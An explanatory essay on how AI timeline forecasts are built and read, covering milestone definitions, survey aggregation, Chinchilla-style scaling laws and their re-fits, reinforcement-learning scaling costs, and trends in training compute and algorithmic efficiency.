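# How technical knowledge of current AI systems informs estimates of when advanced AI will arrive

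## What a timeline estimate is and what it needs to know about AI systems

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The best-known level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Forecasters define AGI in different ways, and many now prefer narrower milestones, such as AI that can do the research of an AI company. Governments, safety researchers and AI companies use the estimates to judge how long they have to prepare.

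Published timeline estimates differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The median expert expected AGI around 2050, if it comes this century. Six months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace an AI company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The estimates differ partly because the two groups disagree about evidence and partly because they forecast different events.

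Much of the evidence is technical. It covers how developers build current AI systems, how the systems' performance changes with more computing power, how quickly they have improved, and how much they already speed up the development of their successors. Forecasters disagree about how much weight to give this evidence and how much to give the record of earlier technologies and predictions.

### Reading a forecast

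A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the dates when a milestone might arrive. For each year t, it gives F(t), the forecaster's probability that the milestone arrives by the end of that year. F(t) never decreases over time, and it may stay below 100% because the milestone may never arrive. The median is the year in which F(t) first reaches 50%. An interval, such as the span from the year F(t) reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%, shows how unsure the forecaster is.

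Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Quoting this as "AGI in 2034" omits the one-in-four chance of arrival by 2027, which may matter more than the median to somebody planning safety measures. The forecast is also skewed towards later dates, with seven years between the 25% date and the median and eleven between the median and the 75% date. In a distribution skewed this way, the single most likely year (the mode) usually comes before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, around such a modal year. They later added a note that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later.

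Many forecasts, including the LEAP date, are conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it will exist by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional median is the date when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which is around 2057 on a straight line between the panel's dates. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. The panellists were forecasting whether more than half of their own panel will agree that AGI exists. Questions about what a panel will think are easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected an error of that kind in *Introducing LEAP* after readers found it.

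Other conditions exclude whole scenarios. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" of AI development, so a reader who thinks a slowdown quite possible has to adjust the forecast to account for it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a milestone had a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown were 30%, the overall chance would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. The adjustment would change the milestone from likely to slightly unlikely without any change of view about the technology.

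Organisers of expert surveys must also combine many people's answers into one curve. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked each participant for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each participant's answers, and averaged the curves. Both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The published band around such an average is also easy to misread. It narrowed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys because a larger sample made the estimate of the average view more precise, not because the researchers agreed more.

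### Milestones that sound alike

| Milestone | What counts as reaching it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Physical work; systems that a company keeps to itself |
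| High-level machine intelligence, HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Actual adoption; tasks where being human is the point, such as jury service |
| Superhuman AI researcher, SAR (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Work outside AI research; public release |

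Under these definitions, a forecast of a SAR in 2027 is consistent with a forecast of AGI in 2050, because a company could have a SAR on its own servers long before anyone sells, at an acceptable price, a system that outperforms most lawyers and accountants. The definition of HLMI is stricter still, since "every task" includes plumbing and surgery.

But differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is close to the LEAP panel's AGI apart from the conditions on price and sale. Yet the panel's numbers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. However, the panel answered before the evidence that changed Lifland and colleagues' estimates came out.

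A careful definition doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. Grace and colleagues asked some participants about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The gap persists in the survey's latest round, which was answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives that round's dates as 2042 and 2098. The researchers cannot fully explain the gap. Small differences in wording and question order may account for much of it, which is a reason to distrust any single survey date.

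Forecasts also differ in whether they date the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, or its measurable effects on society. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate these three stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and the researchers checked. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Astral Codex Ten estimates a 25% chance that the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them will be under three years, and a 50% chance that it will be under ten.

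### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a computer combines with an input to calculate an output. Developers make it using data, algorithms (the instructions for learning from the data) and compute (the processing power of specialised chips).

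Pretraining comes first and has usually taken the most compute. Developers break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, repeating this across trillions of tokens. Developers don't write the resulting skills in by hand, so they cannot tell from a larger model's design what it will be able to do and have to train and test it to find out.

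The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse gives this as one explanation for the especially fast gains in those two fields. Forecasters therefore have reason to be cautious about expecting similar gains in jobs where people disagree over what good work looks like. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI can speed up AI research, since programming is a large part of that research.

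Inference compute is the computation a model uses when people run it after training, and they can choose how much it uses. A model often does better when it writes out a long chain of reasoning or makes several attempts before settling on an answer, so a test score describes the model's performance with a particular amount of inference compute.

A model by itself only turns input into output. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in ordinary software that runs it in a loop. The model produces a command, such as to search the web or run a program, and the software carries it out and feeds the result back as new input. This repeats until the task is finished. Improving this software can let a model achieve more without new training, so forecasters who count only training runs miss some of the progress.

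### Compute, effective compute and the logarithmic scale

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training a network with N parameters on D tokens of data takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the same model takes only about 2 × N FLOP per token, so the compute used to train it could in theory let it process 30 trillion tokens. This difference between training and running compute underlies one AI researcher's estimate, reported by Hastings-Woodhouse, that it will be possible to run millions of automated researchers in parallel by 2027.

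Quantities like these grow by multiplication, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number, usually ten. A 10,000-fold increase is then four steps, or four orders of magnitude, which is roughly how much training compute grew between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and its GPT-4 in 2023. Growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend into the future, and forecasters may perhaps do so too readily.

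Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If a company uses ten times as much compute, and its methods need a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold, or about one and a half orders of magnitude.

A forecaster can use effective compute to turn a requirement into a date. If a milestone needs R more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the supply grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the wait is R/g years. For illustration, if R = 3 and g = 1, the wait is three years. If the forecaster has underestimated the requirement tenfold, the wait is four years instead. If growth is half as fast as assumed, the wait is six years. A large error about the requirement can therefore shift the date less than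 a modest error about growth.

Two weaknesses remain. First, compute and algorithms are not independent, since, according to a study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, the biggest algorithmic advances have historically needed large increases in hardware to develop and test. Second, nobody can observe R. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and colleagues belong, has estimated it for one milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first judged what time horizon such a system would need, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. From that, the group estimated how much effective compute the system would need.

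### From inputs to risk

Every forecast that uses such facts follows the same chain of inference: inputs produce capability, enough capability amounts to a milestone, and the milestone brings some risk closer.

To estimate capability from inputs, a forecaster needs to know how performance responds to more compute, more data and better methods, and how long each of these can keep growing. Capable AI also helps to find better methods, so the forecaster needs to estimate how much it speeds up overall progress. A research staff that is 1.7 times as productive does not produce progress 1.7 times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the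 speed-up due to AI. The public cannot fully check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work).

A forecaster then has to relate test results to the work specified in the milestone. Most tests consist of self-contained tasks with a clear score, while real jobs involve overlapping tasks that depend on context the model may not have. The forecaster therefore needs to know how well test scores predict useful output and which abilities are still missing. For a SAR, the missing ability may be research taste, the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The abilities missing for HLMI include the physical skill to load a dishwasher.

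Sarma and colleagues stress that systems well short of AGI might still do serious harm in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion. An AGI date is the wrong guide to when those dangers will arrive. To estimate that, a forecaster needs evidence on what a system can do when used by someone who means harm, whether its safeguards hold, and whether its developers can still check and correct it.

The date matters because safety work takes time. A method for checking that a model is safe helps only if it is ready before the model is in use, and Rodriguez notes that each faster round of development leaves less time for the check. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a SAR (make it reliably pursue the aims they intend), and they call for an industry-wide pause. Policy advice also depends on dates. Sarma and colleagues describe crisis exercises from 2024 in which participants'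 recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it collapses when nothing happens in 2027.

### Technical detail or base rates

Some forecasters skip the chain and start from base rates, the record of how often or how fast comparable things have happened. Electricity took two to four decades after its first adoption in American factories to raise productivity across the sector. People predicting human-level AI have tended to place it 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, although the data are thin. Given this record, a forecast of a year or two looks like the familiar mistake of expecting change too soon. Forecasters who work from technical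 detail reply that human-level AI has no close precedent, so the choice of comparison determines the result, whereas the growth of compute can be measured.

The AI Futures Project's record offers evidence for both sides. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had given that figure a chance of under 4%. A method whose dates shift by years depending on one poorly known number should have wide error bars. But because the method includes that number explicitly, new evidence could correct it, whereas the same evidence would not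 have changed a base rate taken from electrification.

Many forecasters mix the two. Astral Codex Ten bases the early part of its forecast largely on the trend in time horizons. It also gives some probability to dates after 2045, partly to account for the view that AI will turn out to be a normal technology.

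## Training experiments and scaling laws

Forecasters start by inferring a model's capability from the inputs to its training, and the best measurements of that relationship come from training experiments. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then fit a scaling law, a formula relating a model's error to its size, training data or compute. Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs that cost too much to repeat. Forecasters want to know how much better a model would become with a hundred times the compute, and whether that would be enough to reach a milestone.

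In pretraining, the error is called the loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it a 10% chance would have a loss of about 2.3.

### The experiments of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The loss followed power laws, meaning that each doubling of parameters, data or compute multiplied the loss by a constant factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied it by about 0.95, and ten times the compute multiplied it by about 0.89. Some of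 these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

The fitted curves also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers then built very large models and trained most of them on roughly 300 billion tokens.

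Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between size and data in three ways: taking the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, comparing models of different sizes at the same fixed compute, and fitting one formula to all the final losses. By all three methods, they found that parameters and data should increase in roughly equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests and averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark,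 more than seven points above Gopher.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to a model smaller as a training run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, whatever the amount of data. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than it would if the schedule had been planned to end there, so their losses for smaller amounts of data were misleadingly high. Many of their models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in the trend as models grew. A curve that is smooth over many orders of magnitude can therefore still mislead if the experiments behind it held an important factor fixed.

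### The formula and a worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Their sum is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

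The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the reducible loss is about 0.25 and the total loss about 1.94. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten raises compute, which is about 6 × N × D, a hundredfold, from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The size term falls to 0.038 and the data term to 0.086, which halves the reducible loss to about 0.12 and lowers the total to about 1.81. Halving the reducible loss again would take another hundredfold increase in compute.

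The same formula gives the best split of a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Making the model 1% larger reduces the size term by about α% of its value, but the developer must then use 1% less data, which raises the data term by about β% of its value. At the best split these two effects cancel, so α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 for the left side and 0.046 for the right. They imply that the model should have been smaller and trained on far more data, at a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter, which their other two methods supported.

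In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, traced this inconsistency to an error in the original fit. They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best constants, which the original researchers confirmed, and rounding the constants for publication had made the fit worse. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would also have required some 600,000 training runs. With the new constants, both sides of the equation come to about 0.028 for Chinchilla, which agrees with a ratio of about 20.

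| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues, re-fitted |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Reducible loss, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible loss, ten times both | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Total loss, before and after | 1.94 and 1.81 | 1.97 and 1.89 |

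In both fits, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by half or slightly more. The fits use largely the same experiments, but their estimates of the floor, below which more compute cannot reduce the loss, differ by as much as the whole gain from that increase. The published constants give a total loss of 1.81 for the larger model. This is slightly below the floor in the re-fit, so under the newer constants no amount of compute would reach it.

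Chinchilla's advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data has held up better than its fitted constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that some of the original parameter counts were about 7% higher than the standard formula gives, and that the advice held up despite discrepancies of this kind. Predicting the loss of a much larger model is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to only the original runs that used less compute, then used it to predict the runs that used more. The formula described the full dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened, up to a factor of 50.

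Developers no longer closely follow the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train smaller models on far more data than the ratio recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A forecaster who knows only a model's training compute therefore cannot read its loss off the compute-optimal curve.

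### From loss to capability

In the worked example, a hundred times the compute raises the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct token from about 14% to about 16%. A forecaster cannot tell from those two numbers whether the larger model can write a working program or find a flaw in a proof.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities cannot be predicted from smaller models. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and it collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which models scored near chance until they reached a certain scale and then did much better. If useful abilities do appear this way, a forecaster could see no progress towards a milestone until shortly before it arrives.

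Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰. The score rises from 0.1% to 11% as p goes from 50% to 80%, and from 35% to 90% as p goes from 90% to 99%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the improvement became gradual.

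The reply removes much of the mystery, but it doesn't mean that useful work will arrive gradually. A program with one wrong line may fail to run, so the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. The jump in that score also comes later for longer tasks. At 99% reliability per step, a model finishes a ten-step task 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. To predict the score, a forecaster needs to know the model's reliability at each step, the number of steps, and whether the model can notice and fix its own mistakes, none of which the loss measures directly.

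Some predictions of benchmark scores have succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of a programming benchmark from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. It also says that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gives the example of a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

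In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to test the link under tighter control. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then tested them on chess puzzles. The mix of model size and data that gave the lowest loss on unseen games also gave close to the best puzzle scores. This supports using loss as a guide to performance when the test closely resembles the training data. But chess puzzles have one right answer and take a few moves, and most professional work is much further from a language model's training text.

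### Scaling reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss became a less complete guide to a model's abilities once developers began to put much more compute into reinforcement learning (RL). RL usually has no equivalent measure, so researchers track the share of tasks the model gets right. Because that share cannot exceed 100%, a power law that improves without limit is the wrong curve to fit.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

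R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the initial pass rate. A is now the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, for example, a model makes about 9% of its possible gain by a tenth of C_mid, 50% by C_mid and 91% by ten times C_mid.

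The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. The ceiling on the pass rate depended on the method. Using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while many other changes affected only how fast the model approached it. Some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings, so a comparison of short runs could pick the wrong method. A flattening RL curve is therefore evidence of a limit only for the method, model and set of problems tested.

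In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. That is impressive for planning training runs, but it extends the curve only twofold. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that predictions over a similar range were reliable for mathematics but more variable for coding and planning tasks.

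The ceiling is also difficult to estimate in practice. Shen and colleagues point out that shorter runs cannot pin it down, because the S-curve levels off only after very long training. Most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve, so they fitted a straight line to that part, with each tenfold increase in RL compute adding the same number of points. In their chess models, pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL, and models pretrained on more data also improved faster during RL. As the total budget grew, so did the share of it that RL needed for the best results, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Better pretraining and more RL therefore support each other, so a forecaster cannot simply add up separate gains from the two.

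The choice of score matters as much here as in the dispute over emergence. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games. The average game score did not extrapolate well, because points in a game don't track learning evenly. They then compared the agents in pairs on identical game levels and converted the wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend held for up to a hundred times more compute. On the usual Elo scale, a 224-point lead means winning about 78% of contests. Elo ratings measure only how agents compare with one another, so the measure that extrapolates well is again hard to translate into a milestone, such as being able to do a particular job.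 Zheng and colleagues also found that in one game the best model size temporarily fell as compute rose, and they doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

Researchers also disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only does the latter, the pretrained model limits what RL can add. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared each with its original version. On most mathematics tests, the trained model was more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. On a puzzle task that the original model almost always failed, one of the trained models improved on both measures, with its success rate within 1,024 attempts rising from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues found that RL led a model to play correct moves on hard chess puzzles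 that it had almost never tried before training. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, though gains in one field did not consistently carry over to others.

### The cost of further gains

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that gains from RL will soon become too expensive to continue. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart, which covers o1 and its successor o3, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase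 in compute.

Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three orders of magnitude. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching the same increase would take six orders of magnitude more RL compute, or a million times more.

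Early gains were nevertheless cheap because RL began as a small part of training. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord judged in October 2025 that leading companies were close to this point, with perhaps one more tenfold increase to come before cheap scaling ended. That would leave inference compute as the main way to turn more computing power into better results, and its cost, unlike that of training, recurs every time the model does a task.

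Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of RL comes from longer and more expensive outputs, but argues that this extra cost falls quickly. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, as smaller models come to match larger ones, models reason more concisely, and chips and software improve. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. Eight months later GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell rapidly across several kinds of benchmark. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models,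 which tend to be more brittle in other work.

Epoch AI also considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. The o1 charts have few data points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from their compute axes. Methods have probably improved since then. The best method that Khatri and colleagues tested improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one, although the tests used far less compute than o1 or o3. If better methods doubled the slope for frontier models too, Ord's millionfold increase would shrink to a thousandfold. But even that would multiply total training costs by about 500 for a developer already spending equally on RL and pretraining, so Ord's warning about cost is more robust than his particular number.

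The two positions are also partly about different events, since Ord considers the cost of reaching a capability for the first time and Epoch AI considers how quickly that cost falls afterwards. A company might pay almost any price for the first AI that can do its research, so falling prices matter less for the date of a superhuman AI researcher than for the date of AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which can cost at most five times as much as human labour. If the first capable system cost fifty times as much as human labour and its price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would take about 12 to 17 months to reach that limit. Shortages could lengthen the delay, and Epoch AI itself expects a likely shortage of computing power to push up the price of frontier models.

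A rising cost per task can also be misleading, because models now take on larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates this from spending more compute on the same task. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human for tasks they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. If this is right, inference costs have not yet become a serious obstacle to automation. METR estimates that Anthropic has been progressing at about twice its historical rate, which is also hard to reconcile with a general slowdown so far, though the estimate cannot show how much of the progress came from RL.

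### Why a scaling law gives no date

Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that have predictive value. They are most reliable when a developer uses the same method and similar data with perhaps ten or a hundred times more compute. A forecaster can then expect the loss to fall by roughly the amount the curve gives, and treat a large shortfall as a sign that something has changed. The experiments also justify expecting each further gain to require a multiple of the previous compute. They give much weaker support to predictions about runs with thousands of times more compute than the largest one tested, or about work unlike anything in the tests.

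Scaling laws relate loss to compute, so to predict a date, a forecaster must also predict how fast compute will grow, which depends on money, chips, electricity and data. Suppose a milestone required halving Chinchilla's reducible loss, and so a hundred times its compute. Reaching that much compute would take 3.3 years if compute grew fourfold a year, or 6.6 years if it grew twofold. Better algorithms would shorten both waits by reducing the loss achieved with a given amount of compute, since a scaling law describes only the methods researchers used when they measured it.

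The forecaster also has to know which loss corresponds to the milestone, which nobody knows. If reducible loss had to fall to a quarter of Chinchilla's rather than half, reaching the milestone would take about 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times. With compute growing fourfold a year, that would double the wait from 3.3 to 6.6 years. Losses are not comparable between models that break text into tokens differently, so no single target value applies to all models. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by stating its requirement for an automated coder as a time horizon, but the loss experiments did not measure how time horizons grow with effective compute.

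## Trends in computing power and the models that turn them into dates

Researchers can measure, at least roughly, how quickly developers are getting more compute, but they have to guess how much compute a milestone requires. The best-known way to make that guess has been to compare AI training with the human brain.

### How fast compute has grown

Few developers publish how much compute they use, so researchers estimate it. If they know a model's number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), they can apply the 6 × N × D rule. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

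In 2024, Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI plotted such estimates against release dates and found that the training compute of frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, gives a factor of 3.6, based on Epoch AI numbers that combine data for 2020 to 2025 with AI companies' plans for the next few years.

Growth in compute is the product of growth in developers' spending, FLOP per dollar, and the length of training runs. Runs cannot keep getting longer for many years, because a developer that trains a model for too long will be overtaken by rivals who started later with better chips and methods.

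To estimate FLOP per dollar, researchers divide each chip's speed by its price and fit a trend across release dates. The result depends on the period and chips they choose. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, so FLOP per dollar would grow about 32% a year, although the price had halved only every three to four years between 2008 and 2018. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* gave about an 80% chance that this was too optimistic, because chip-making was approaching physical limits. One reader replied that compute for AI could get cheaper faster than compute in general, thanks to chips designed for AI, better networking and less precise arithmetic. According to a 2026 post, Cotra's assumption turned out to be close to the measured trend.

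Spending has grown faster than price-performance. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of a training run, counting electricity and the share of the chips' value used up during the run, had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. On a logarithmic scale, that would account for roughly two-thirds of a 3.6-fold annual increase in compute. Most of the recent growth in compute has therefore come from companies choosing to increase their spending, which they could stop doing.

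Skilled forecasters without a special interest in AI underestimated this spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest held in 2022. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier contests) expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, whereas Cotra expected $1 billion in 2025. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 had already cost about $40 million in 2023. *Who’s right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* predicted that both forecasts would be wrong, but that the superforecasters' would be much further off.

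### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than hardware progress because researchers have to compare models that differ in size, data and purpose. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected over 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which the same parameters and data yield better performance each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so methods became nearly three times as efficient each year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to efficiency growing by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

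Epoch AI's December 2025 work estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about six each year, with a very wide range. In the same month, Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated a factor of 16 to 60.

Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure capability. Ho and colleagues used the loss on text, whereas the two later estimates are based on benchmark scores. Developers have improved those scores through reinforcement learning and training data chosen for particular skills, and both methods can work without making a model much better at predicting ordinary text.

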